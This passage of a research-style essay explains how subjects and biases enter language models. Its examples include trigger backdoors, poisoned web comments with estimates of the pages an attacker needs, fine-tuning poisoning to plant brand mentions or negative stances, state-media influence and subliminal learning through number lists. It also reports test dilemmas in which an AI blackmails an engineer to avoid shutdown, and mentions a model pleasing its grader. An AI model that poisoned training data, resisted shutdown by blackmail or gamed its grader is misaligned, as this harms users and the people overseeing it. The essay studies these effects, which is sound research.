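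The attack worked if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 were enough at every model size tested, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

The number of documents needed probably stays the same because no clean document contains the trigger. However large the corpus, gibberish follows the trigger in all 250 cases. To give a chatbot a favourite subject, training would have to make the subject come up without a trigger, in contexts where a great deal of clean text leads to other subjects. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many documents that would take.

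The same team got similar results for switching from English to German and, in fine-tuning, for complying with harmful requests, but both behaviours also appeared only after a trigger. Further clean pretraining gradually weakened the switch to German, and the team did not test whether a habit planted in pretraining survives the training that turns a base model into an assistant. More complicated behaviour may need more poisoned text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), planted behaviour for AI agents barely took hold at the lowest poisoning rates.

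When clean text competes with false text, the amount of clean text seems to matter. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued the pretraining of several models on a mixture that included false answers to factual questions. The models came to prefer the false answer in 5–9% of cases at a poison ratio of 0.1, and in 27–33% at a ratio of 0.5.

### From a comment box to a corpus

An outsider who wants to poison a corpus first has to get text into it. Graf and colleagues looked at comment sections, where anyone with a script can write on thousands of other people's pages. They detected comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which many developers build their corpora. To avoid vandalising real sites, they replaced existing comments in saved copies of the pages with short questions and answers of their own, about 37 words long, and ran the copies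 through the Dolma 3 process. The planted text survived the conversion from web page to plain text in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of those pages passed all the filters. Multiplying the three gives

$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013,$$

so a page picked at random has about a 0.13% chance of carrying the text into the corpus. Advertisements, which outsiders also place on other people's pages, turned out to be useless for this purpose: among more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages, not one held a text advertisement.

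At that rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into a corpus would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which automated commenting could manage. It is harder than it sounds, because in a separate count of pages with comments, fewer than a quarter accepted posts from people without an account. Another difficulty is that the figure of 250 comes from the gibberish experiment, where planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while one of these comments has perhaps fifty.

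Graf and colleagues then tested what such text does to a model. They chose three pairs of competitors: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote sixty questions with answers that favoured the first name, on grounds such as comfort, safety or cost, and used forty of them to poison the training data. They pretrained models of five sizes on data in which this text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. Afterwards they fine-tuned the models on ordinary chat and safety examples that contained none of this text.

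For the test they took the twenty questions they had held back and compared the probabilities of two answers, identical except that the competitors' names had changed places. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model gave the higher probability to the answer that favoured the planted name, so a model with no preference would get about 50%. These are the averages for the smallest and largest models:

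| Model | No planted text | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters, pretrained | 55.3% | 58.3% | 64.8% | 73.9% |
| The same after fine-tuning | 56.5% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, pretrained | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| The same after fine-tuning | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.6% | 54.0% |

The base models clearly learned the preference. At the lowest rate, the larger one shifted more, probably because it trained on more text and therefore on more planted tokens, about 520,000 against 26,000. At ten times that rate, the small model trained on about 260,000 planted tokens and shifted by 9.5 points, close to the large model's 11.2. The three sizes in between fit the same pattern fairly well, so the absolute amount of planted text seems to matter more than its share here too, as it did for the gibberish. That makes sense if few other documents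 compare Citroën with Renault. The experiment used far more than 250 comments, since 520,000 tokens are roughly 10,000 comments. Planting that many would take attempts on some eight million pages.

Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. At the highest rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest less than 15%. A remaining shift of two or three points on so few questions may be little more than noise. When the researchers left out labels such as "Q:" and "A:", which would make the comments easy to filter, the largest model was 0.3 points below its clean counterpart. Commercial chatbots are much larger and go through much more training after pretraining, so on this evidence a brand would gain little from the method, although nobody has tested it at that scale.

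Every test question named both competitors, so even a large shift would have been a change in the model's stance, not in how often it brought up either company. The planted text also names both companies, so if it made the model mention one more often, it would probably do the same for the other. To test this, the researchers would have had to ask about cars in general and count how often each name came up.

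### The Pravda network

The best-known claim of poisoning outside a laboratory concerns Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites mostly repackage material from Russian state media and influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, had already warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

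In March 2025 the misinformation tracker NewsGuard published an audit that tested ten chatbots on fifteen false stories from a Moscow-based network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. According to The Decoder, the chatbots debunked the stories in 48.2% of answers and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%.

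An article can reach a chatbot's answer in two ways. A crawler may collect it for a corpus, and it then influences models later trained on that corpus for as long as they are in use. Or the chatbot may search the web while answering and add the article to its context, which can happen on the day of publication and stops when the search engine drops the site. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote about "retrieved data" and mentioned both search results and crawlers. The distinction was soon lost, as in Meduza's headline *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), which mentioned only training. The audit couldn't establish that training was responsible, because a false story reads the same whichever way it reached the answer.

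*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an academic audit in the *Misinformation Review*, offered another explanation. On 22 April 2025 the researchers gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok thirteen prompts, several times each, from Manchester and Bern. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, nearly all of them from Copilot. Only four of the 34 used the citation to support the claim. All the citations appeared in answers to very specific questions that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers concluded that chatbots fall back on Pravda in a *data void*, where a search turns up little else. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

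The links are good evidence for live search, because a chatbot that cites a page has usually just fetched it. The narrowness of the questions is weaker evidence than the researchers think. They expected successful grooming to show up across all kinds of prompts, but planted training text would also have its strongest effect in a data void, where there is little other text on the topic, as in Pellmouth. A void also doesn't rule out manipulation, since someone may have noticed the gap and filled it on purpose. A cleaner test would put the same questions to the same models with search switched off, or use false stories that first appeared after a model's training data ended.

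Several follow-ups appeared in 2026. In July the British think tank Demos tested chatbots on claims from a different Russian outlet, the EU-sanctioned Foundation to Battle Injustice. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported the claims and 52% rebutted them. In October GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large both repeated contested or false claims in about seven out of ten answers to questions on topics that mainstream news had barely covered. GDI attributes this to live search. In December Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) described by far the largest audit, which automatically generated questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine.

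| Audit | What the questions were about | Answers | Share repeating the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Fifteen false stories from the Pravda network | Ten chatbots | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | Thirteen prompts, some broad and some narrow | 416 | 5% |
| Demos, as reported by InternetUA | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | 3,000 | About 17% |
| GDI | Topics with little mainstream coverage | 128 per model | 70% and 71% |
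| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% |

The audits also used different models and scoring, but the choice of questions probably explains most of the variation in their results. The rate is very high for questions on topics that lack reliable coverage and low across a broad set of questions. Greene and Shapiro found it was even lower for questions that did not start from propaganda themes, so an ordinary question about Ukraine is unlikely to produce a Kremlin story. None of the audits measured how readily a model brings up a subject on its own, because the questions had already raised it.

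Russian organisations do seem to be trying to sway chatbots. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported on 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. According to InternetUA's summary, *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), the documents include plans for imitations of Wikipedia and some 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, meant to influence both search engines and chatbots. These plans show only what the company intended, so the evidence on results comes from the audits.

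The better evidence that state media can influence a model through training comes from China. Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on news that the Chinese government had scripted. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Training on other Chinese text also made the answers more favourable, but less so.

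The training data of commercial models is secret, so the researchers tested these models indirectly. They gave the models the first ten words of phrases distinctive of state media. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases word for word, which strongly suggests that those phrases were in their training data. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China in Chinese and in English. Human raters who did not know which was which found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions on other subjects. Ordinary differences between what Chinese and English speakers write could explain part of that gap. Like the Citroën experiment, all this evidence concerns what a model says about a subject when asked.

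### Chatbot prose in the next corpus

Crawlers also collect text that people have written with chatbots, including the words that chatbots use especially often. "Delves" became about 68 times as common in scientific abstracts between 2020 and 2024. If a developer trained a new model on equal amounts of text from abstracts of those two years, the word would appear in the training data at about 35 times its 2020 rate, even before any later training could make the model more likely to use it.

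Whether the habit then grows depends on two quantities. Let $h$ be the rate at which people use a word by themselves, $a$ the share of the corpus that chatbots wrote, and $L$ the lift that later training gives the word over its rate $r$ in the corpus. The rate in the next corpus is

$$r_{\text{next}}=(1-a)\,h+a\,L\,r.$$

Suppose 10% of the text comes from chatbots (an invented figure) and the starting point is $r=h$. With a lift of 5, the rate rises to 1.4 times the human rate, then 1.6, then 1.7, and settles at 1.8. With a lift of 20, it rises to 2.9 times the human rate, then 6.7, then 14.3, and would keep climbing if nothing intervened. The rate levels off only if $aL<1$. The same calculation applies to topics and words.

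Developers can keep a chatbot's word habits from passing to the next model by filtering out machine-written pages or training against the habit. Readers also get sick of a word and edit it out. Chance matters too, because if chatbots happen not to write a rare word in one round, the next round has fewer examples of it to learn from. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* treats this kind of drift as a property of any loop in which models learn from model-written text.

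People pick up the words too. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites evidence that words ChatGPT favours became abruptly more common in spontaneous human speech within two years of its release. This raises $h$ itself in the formula, so even if a developer removed every page written by a chatbot, the remaining text would still include the words of people who now talk a little like one.

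## Fine-tuning examples, with and without the topic in them

Graf and colleagues' planted comments lost most of their effect after the models trained on ordinary chat examples. Text planted among the chat examples has a much larger effect. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, mixed ten altered examples into a thousand ordinary ones. In one version of the experiment, a chosen word then appeared in more than half of the poems the models wrote.

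This is mainly because a developer wraps every fine-tuning example in the chat template, so the model learns what to write after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and every later conversation contains the same marker. There was little competing text about Pellmouth, but hardly any user asked about it. There is also little competing text for the start of an assistant's answer, because a base model was trained on few documents in this format, and every user's conversation reaches that point. A few thousand examples can therefore set the assistant's default manner, including how long its answers are, when it apologises, and what it uses as examples.

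The way developers count errors adds to the effect. They usually ignore the question $x$ and train only on the tokens of the answer $y$, so the error for one example is

$$-\sum_i\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}).$$

When Sun and colleagues also counted errors on the questions, the planted word's average rate fell from 38.6% to 17.7%. Fine-tuning also repeats the same examples several times (six in their study), whereas most pretraining text appears once or a few times.

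### Answers that mention a brand

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes an early test of how many training answers must mention a brand before a model starts mentioning it too. The researchers took 52,000 instructions with answers by GPT-4 and replaced between 1% and 10% of the answers with ones that still followed the instruction but mentioned McDonald's. They trained three sizes of OPT, an open base model, on this data and gave each one about 15,000 human-written instructions from a different collection. Then they counted the share of answers that mentioned McDonald's. This is a true mention rate, since the test instructions did not ask for the brand.

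The rate rose with the share of altered answers, and the larger models were more susceptible. Llama 2, a newer model about the same size as the largest OPT, was less affected when 5% or less of the data was altered. Asked for dinner party ideas, one model suggested a McDonald's theme. Another explained REST, a standard way for programs to exchange data over the web, and added that many companies use it, "including McDonald's". A third put McDonald's at the top of a list of Sweden's most famous companies. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the problem.

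The researchers picked the altered examples at random, so nothing in an instruction indicates whether its answer should mention McDonald's. If the test had sampled from the model's probabilities, a model trained on 5% altered answers should have mentioned the brand in 5% of its own, reproducing the share in its training text as in pretraining. The software instead always took the most probable next token, so a 5% chance spread over every sentence would have produced no mentions. The brand could appear only where it had become the most likely continuation. The published answers fit this, since most of them use it as an example, in a list or as a place to eat. When the researchers inserted "at McDonald's" at random places in the original answers, the models picked it up much less, presumably because nothing in the text predicted where it would appear.

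An invented brand, Snake Emporium, had a stronger effect than McDonald's, perhaps because pretraining had not tied the name to other behavior.

A change in stance can take even fewer examples. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023), 26 altered examples, or 0.05% of the data, raised the share of negative answers about Joe Biden from 0% to 26%. Few of the other examples can have been about Biden, so there was little to offset the altered ones. The McDonald's experiment is the better guide to emphasis, because the questions in this one had already raised the subject.

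Both experiments involve a hypothetical attacker, but words about a topic can get into fine-tuning data without anyone planting them. OpenAI found words for creatures in its own fine-tuning data after its models started writing about goblins.

### Ten examples in a thousand

Sun and colleagues asked which features of the altered examples matter. They fine-tuned twelve open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples from twenty ordinary tasks plus ten examples from a creative task, such as writing a poem from a title. The ten answers mentioned a year, an animal, a place or a person. This was always the same one in the fixed version, such as Guatemala, but could be any member of a group in the category version, such as any country in Central America. The researchers then had the models write 500 new poems and counted how many contained the word or a member of the group.

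| Ten altered examples, each with | One mention | Five mentions |
|---|---|---|
| The same word every time | 26.0% | 57.7% |
| Any member of a category | 21.1% | 50.4% |

Repeating the word within an answer roughly doubled the rate. Whether a fixed word or a category worked better depended on the kind of word. With five mentions, years reached 77.9% as a category and 64.5% as a fixed word, while people's names reached 12.7% as a category and 50.4% as a fixed word. The models had evidently learned a rule about years, because the ten altered examples contained seven different years and the models went on to use 39 on average. With names, they mostly repeated the two or three they had seen. A model can therefore generalise from a few examples to a whole subject, so a search of the training data for the exact word it now overuses may find nothing.

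The animal figures need some caution. Poems mention birds anyway, and the untouched models' rate of zero applies to other tasks, not to poems.

Longer answers weakened the effect. With one fixed mention per example, the average rate fell from 33.7% for 100-word answers to 11.4% for 1,000-word answers. Sun and colleagues think the length dilutes the signal, and a further test on one model supports them. When the word always came in the first fifth of a long answer, the rate for "Guatemala" rose from 15.4% to 55.6%. Putting it in the last fifth also raised the rate, to 43.8%, so a predictable position may matter as much as an early one. Rates were also lower for stories that had to include given facts, which leave less room for anything else.

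Outside the creative task, the planted word appeared in 0.47% of answers on average, and never in more than 6.6%. Mentions of McDonald's, by contrast, had spread to answers about web programming. This is probably because the McDonald's examples covered every kind of instruction, while all ten poisoned examples here were of one kind, and the model could learn from the thousand others where not to mention Guatemala. The 33 narrowly fine-tuned models described earlier had no such contrasting examples. Anyone who measures a mention rate on general questions could miss a strong emphasis that is confined to poems.

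These results may not carry over to the way large companies train. Most come from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves computing resources by freezing the model's original weights and training a small set of additional ones. When Sun and colleagues trained all the weights of three models instead, the average rate was 4.7%, against 43.1% with LoRA. They attribute this gap to dilution as well, but they also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, which may account for some of the difference.

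### Documents that describe the assistant

A developer can also use this sensitivity on purpose. Anthropic's constitution is a long document that sets out how Claude should act and why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of training a model to follow it. They judged the results mainly with fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI about to be shut down learns that the engineer responsible is having an affair, and the test measures how often the AI resorts to blackmail.

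One method was *synthetic document fine-tuning*. A model writes many documents that look like pretraining text, such as articles or stories, and the developer trains another model on them before the chat examples. Kutasov and colleagues used documents about the constitution and stories in which AIs behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written around blackmail, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Their explanation is that where safety training has a gap, the model falls back on what pretraining taught it about AIs, much of which comes from science fiction. As evidence, they found that the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

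Training on about 10,000 ordinary chat transcripts, in which an assistant declined to misbehave in dilemmas very similar to those in the test, lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set, in which users asked for advice on their own dilemmas, did at least as well with 3 million tokens as the near-copies of the test did with 85 million, and it generalised better to other tests. So training on one sort of conversation can change how a model behaves in a very different sort. The developer wants that effect here, but users complain about it when it leads a chatbot to bring up goblins.

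Training on documents taught the model facts about the constitution better than training on chats with the same content. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a base model has already learned to pick up information from documents, whereas a chat in which the assistant states something unfamiliar may teach it that assistants make things up.

The experiments measured conduct and knowledge, so they don't show whether a model trained on millions of tokens about ethics and its own character will bring these subjects up more often. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes how training could have this kind of effect, in a study of whether a model does what it believes its grader rewards. Suppose researchers train a model on documents stating that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, and it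 starts to write more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have concluded that users like them, or the training may have ended up "simply making list comprehensions more salient".

The researchers trained two copies of the model. The first copy's training documents describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions and another authority, such as the user, that prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents swap these preferences. Both sets of documents cover both styles, so any effect of mere exposure should be about the same in each copy and cancel out when the researchers subtract one copy's results from the other's.

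The part they subtract is what matters for topical emphasis. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a model mentions lighthouses in 1% of everyday answers. One copy is then trained on documents in which the assistant loves lighthouses, and another on documents in which it is sick of them. If the copies go on to mention lighthouses in 6% and 4% of answers, the two-point gap comes from what the documents claimed. Both copies are still far above 1%, most likely because both were trained on so much text about lighthouses. Developers who want to discourage a subject by writing training documents about it should probably run a check like this.

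### Number lists from a teacher that loves owls

In all these cases the training text contains the topic, so a careful developer could find it by searching. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a preference can pass from one model to another through text that never mentions it. They called this *subliminal learning* and published the work in *Nature* in 2026.

The experiment uses two copies of one model. In a system prompt, the researchers tell the first copy, the teacher, that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers and discard any answer that contains something other than numbers in the right format. The second copy, the student, trains on the remaining lists, usually about 10,000 of them, and never receives the owl prompt. The researchers then ask the student questions like "Name your favorite animal using only one word"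 and count how often it answers "owl". They also train a control student on lists from a teacher with no special prompt, to measure how much of any change comes from training on number lists in general.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students of the owl-loving teacher named owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Cloud and colleagues also got the effect with code and with worked solutions to maths problems. When they fine-tuned a teacher to misbehave, it passed on some of its misbehaviour through number lists, even after they removed numbers with bad associations.

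The effect is most reliable when teacher and student start from the same model. Andrew Draganov and colleagues have reported transfer between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions, but Gisler and colleagues point out that hints of the preference remained in their data after filtering. If so, the student may have learned the preference from those hints.

### How numbers can carry a preference

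Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, set out the usual theoretical argument. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that teacher and student start from, and suppose that learning to love owls has moved the teacher a short way to $\theta_0+\varepsilon\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a direction of length 1. Training on number lists then moves the student by some small step $\delta$. The squared distance between the two models changes by

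$$\|\delta\|^2-2\varepsilon\,\delta\cdot\Delta.$$

For a small enough step, the first term is negligible, so the student gets closer to the teacher whenever $\delta\cdot\Delta$ is positive, meaning its step points even slightly in the owl direction.

A simplified calculation shows why it should. Close to $\theta_0$, a change of weights $\Delta$ changes the model's outputs on the number prompts by $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how sensitive each output is to each weight. If the student takes one step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, that step is $\delta=\eta\varepsilon J^{\top}J\Delta$. Therefore

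$$\delta\cdot\Delta=\eta\varepsilon\,\|J\Delta\|^2,$$

which cannot be negative. It is zero only if loving owls made no difference at all to how the teacher writes numbers. The student is trying to match the teacher's numbers, but the cheapest way to do so partly repeats the change that made the teacher love owls, and this affects its answers to other questions as well. The argument needs the shared starting point. In a model with different weights, the direction $\Delta$ might have nothing to do with owls.

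There is a gap in this explanation, however. In the owl experiment, the teacher's weights are the same as the student's, and only its prompt differs. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, deal with this case. The student is learning to write, without the prompt, what the teacher writes with it. If $s^*$ is the teacher's prompt and $s$ any other, the original model's average error on the lists when it has prompt $s$ is

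$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\text{constant}+\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,s)\big).$$

The KL term reaches its minimum of zero when $s=s^*$. In theory, then, no prompt predicts the lists better than the teacher's prompt, so the lists contain information about that prompt.

Hu and colleagues showed that this information can be extracted by searching for a prompt, in a form the model could put into words, that made 10,000 number lists as predictable as possible. In 18 out of 20 runs, the resulting prompt named the right animal. One prompt recovered from the cat lists described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". A person reading the numbers would see no sign of this. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, trained a simple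 classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones, and it did barely better than guessing. The signal is presumably in how likely each number is to follow another under this particular model, rather than in how often each number occurs.

This is a second exception to the rule that a system prompt stops affecting a model once the operator removes it. If a developer fine-tunes a later version on answers a model gave under a system prompt, some of the prompt's effect can end up in the weights, even if every answer looks harmless.

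### Which preferences transfer

Nobody can repeat the original experiment exactly, because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning for the GPT-4.1 models that produced its main results. Van der Weijden and colleagues used three open models instead. The effect was strong in Alibaba's Qwen, weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. They also tested preferences for people, and preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than those for animals. Qwen students of a Trump-loving teacher named Trump in about 78% of their answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. Lists of chess moves also transferred preferences, though less well than numbers.

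Qwen students whose teachers loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Lists of single digits also transmitted preferences better than lists of three-digit numbers, although one would expect them to hold less information. The theory that a student moves toward its teacher does not by itself predict either result.

Gisler and colleagues used ordinary prose instead of numbers. They told the teacher to faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, for example about microscopes. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words connected with the teacher's favourite animal. Both teacher and student were GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. For dolphins and eagles, the researchers also ran a version in which the sentences insulted the favourite animal. The table gives the increase over a control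 student, in percentage points.

| Teacher's favourite | Unrelated sentences | Sentences against the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not significant) | |
| Elephant | 2.6 | |
| Wolf | 2.1 | |

The result for owls, the main example in the original experiment, did not replicate here, and two of the other animals showed little change. The result for wolves is weaker than it looks, because its p-value of 0.026 would not be significant after correcting for testing five animals. The p-values also reflect variation between questions, not between training runs, and other experiments suggest that results depend a good deal on which batch of text the teacher writes.

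Students trained on thousands of paraphrases calling dolphins vicious or ugly named dolphins as their favourite more often if the teacher that wrote the paraphrases favoured dolphins. When a neutral teacher paraphrased the same sentences, the student named dolphins 34.4% of the time, not significantly different from the original model's 31.8%. This bears on the earlier question about salience, because training on thousands of sentences about dolphins did not by itself make a model name them as its favourite. It might still have made the model bring up dolphins more in other conversations, which Gisler and colleagues did not test.

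Hatami and colleagues found weaker effects in models that also process pictures. They fine-tuned a teacher to prefer photographs of one animal, had it count coloured shapes and write numbers in a range that depended on the count, and trained a student on those numbers. In the best case, the student chose the panda out of six animals 40.42% of the time, compared with 30.50% for the control. When the teacher sampled its numbers at random instead of always taking the most probable ones, the difference shrank to 1.58 percentage points. For preferences about features of faces, such as beards or hats, the increases in one model were between 1.33 and 3.5 points, and most were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

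They also asked the models to explain their choices, deleted the animals' names from the explanations and compared the remaining words. The student's wording was closer to its teacher's than the control's was, even when all three models had picked the same picture, so the student had picked up some of its teacher's style as well as its favourite animal.

### Is it an artefact?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. The width of the thin matrices is called the rank, and a higher rank lets training make more complicated changes. In their experiments with Qwen, the preference transferred best at intermediate ranks and less well at low and high ones. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. When they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the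 effect disappeared.

They also found that the effect depended on the system prompt. The original Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of answers. A student trained with Qwen's default prompt named them in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 12.9% when tested with none. Most of the effect came from the word "Qwen" in the default prompt. When the researchers switched off the trained additions at that word and left them on everywhere else, the student largely lost its preference for wolves. The word acted much like the trigger phrase in the gibberish experiment, although nobody had chosen it for that purpose.

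"Artefact" may be too strong a word. Hu and colleagues recovered the teacher's animal even from lists that had left the student unchanged, which suggests that the lists contained the information but the training had failed to transfer it. When they changed the training, such as by adjusting only the table that turns tokens into numbers, some models that had seemed immune picked up the preference. Both groups find that the result depends heavily on how the student learns, but they differ over what to expect from a new training method. Nief and colleagues' account implies that a company that trains all the weights has little to worry about, while Hu and colleagues' account implies that the company should test its own method before assuming so. The second conclusion seems safer, since few companies describe their methods in enough detail for outsiders to test them.

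### From a favourite animal to unprompted mentions

A student that calls the owl its favourite animal does not necessarily bring up owls unprompted, because the question required it to name an animal. Its answer is closer to emphasis than the choice between Citroën and Renault was, since the question doesn't mention owls, but it covers only one narrow context. If users asked a chatbot for its favourite animal in one message out of 10,000, an increase of 48 percentage points in owl answers would add about 48 mentions of owls per million messages, too few for any user to notice.

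Users would notice the preference only if it appeared in answers about other things, and there are some signs that it could. Nief and colleagues describe a student that answered the favourite-animal question with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", which suggests that it had learned a persona and not just a different word. In van der Weijden and colleagues' experiments, only about half of the answers from the animal-loving Qwen students still followed the requested form, compared with 99% for the control, and some of the rest expressed the preference in other ways. The teacher's prompt also told it to imbue its answers with love for the animal, and a student that had absorbed the whole prompt would presumably do the same.

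The filtering works against this, because every example the student learns from shows a teacher that prefers owls answering an unrelated request without mentioning them. If the student learns that behavior too, it should not mention owls until someone asks about them. The dependence on the system prompt is another obstacle, because a chatbot in use rarely has the same prompt it had in training.

The missing experiment would compare how often an owl student and a control student mention owls when both answer the same few thousand everyday requests under a real product's system prompt. Without it, a student's stated favourite is good evidence that a preference can pass through unrelated text, but weak evidence that the chatbot will bring the subject up. The McDonald's study did count unprompted mentions, but its training examples contained the brand's name.

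## Human ratings and the reward model

Raters compare two answers that the chatbot has already written, and the developer records which one they chose. These ratings add no new text about owls or McDonald's to the training data, but they can still steer the chatbot toward a subject. Answers that mention the subject may win slightly more often, and training can turn that slight advantage into a strong tendency to mention it.

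### From votes to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. It gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and assumes that the chance of $y$ beating another answer $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y\succ y')=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}.$$

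Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred, and a response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance. Developers train the reward model on pairs in which raters preferred response $y_w$ to response $y_l$, adjusting its weights to minimize the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. With enough pairs, the score differences match the raters' votes.

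The formula also works in reverse. If a share $s$ of raters prefers one answer to another, its lead is $b=\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one mentions a lighthouse, and 52.4% of raters choose that one. Its lead is

$$b=\ln\frac{0.524}{0.476}\approx0.096.$$

Hardly anyone would notice such a preference. Chance alone would split a hundred comparisons 52 to 48, or more unevenly, about three times in four. A developer would need roughly 1,700 comparisons to distinguish the preference from chance.

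Votes affect how often the chatbot mentions lighthouses only when one answer in the pair mentions them and the other doesn't. If both mention them, the votes can change what the chatbot says about lighthouses but don't train it to bring them up more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) makes the same point about answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user.

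### From scores to habits

At its optimum, reinforcement learning with a penalty $\beta$ reweights each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. If answers that mention a lighthouse score $b$ points more than they otherwise would, the odds of a mention therefore grow by a factor of $e^{b/\beta}$, and a mention rate that starts at $M$ ends at

$$M'=\frac{M\,e^{b/\beta}}{1-M+M\,e^{b/\beta}}.$$

Because $b$ is the logarithm of the ratio of votes, the factor $e^{b/\beta}$ is that ratio raised to the power $1/\beta$. With 52.4% of the votes, the ratio is 1.10. If $\beta$ were 1, the odds of a mention would rise by 10%, in line with the votes. With $\beta=0.1$, training raises 1.10 to the tenth power, which is about 2.6, and a mention rate of 1% becomes 2.6%. With $\beta=0.02$, it raises 1.10 to the fiftieth power, which is about 122, and the chatbot mentions lighthouses in 55% of its answers, which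 no rater wanted. The table shows the final mention rate for several levels of preference, starting from 1%.

| Raters who prefer the answer with the topic | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.05$ | $\beta=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 6.9% |
| 52.4% | 2.6% | 6.5% | 55% |
| 55% | 7.0% | 36% | 99.6% |
| 60% | 37% | 97% | over 99.9% |

A value of 0.1 is realistic. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes using $\beta=0.1$ in a final round of DPO, which aims at the same optimum. Some developers drop the penalty altogether, as in the reinforcement learning of the Olmo 3 models, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). Without the penalty, the best solution is to give the highest-scoring answer every time, however small its lead, and only the length of the training limits how close the model gets to doing so. Olmo 3's reinforcement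 learning rewarded answers that passed automatic checks, though, so raters' tastes did not directly affect that stage.

The calculation describes the result of training to the optimum, but real training usually stops well short of that. The value of $\beta$ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. The calculation also assumes that the lighthouse gets the same small bonus everywhere, but raters who like lighthouses in travel advice will presumably mark them down in tax advice.

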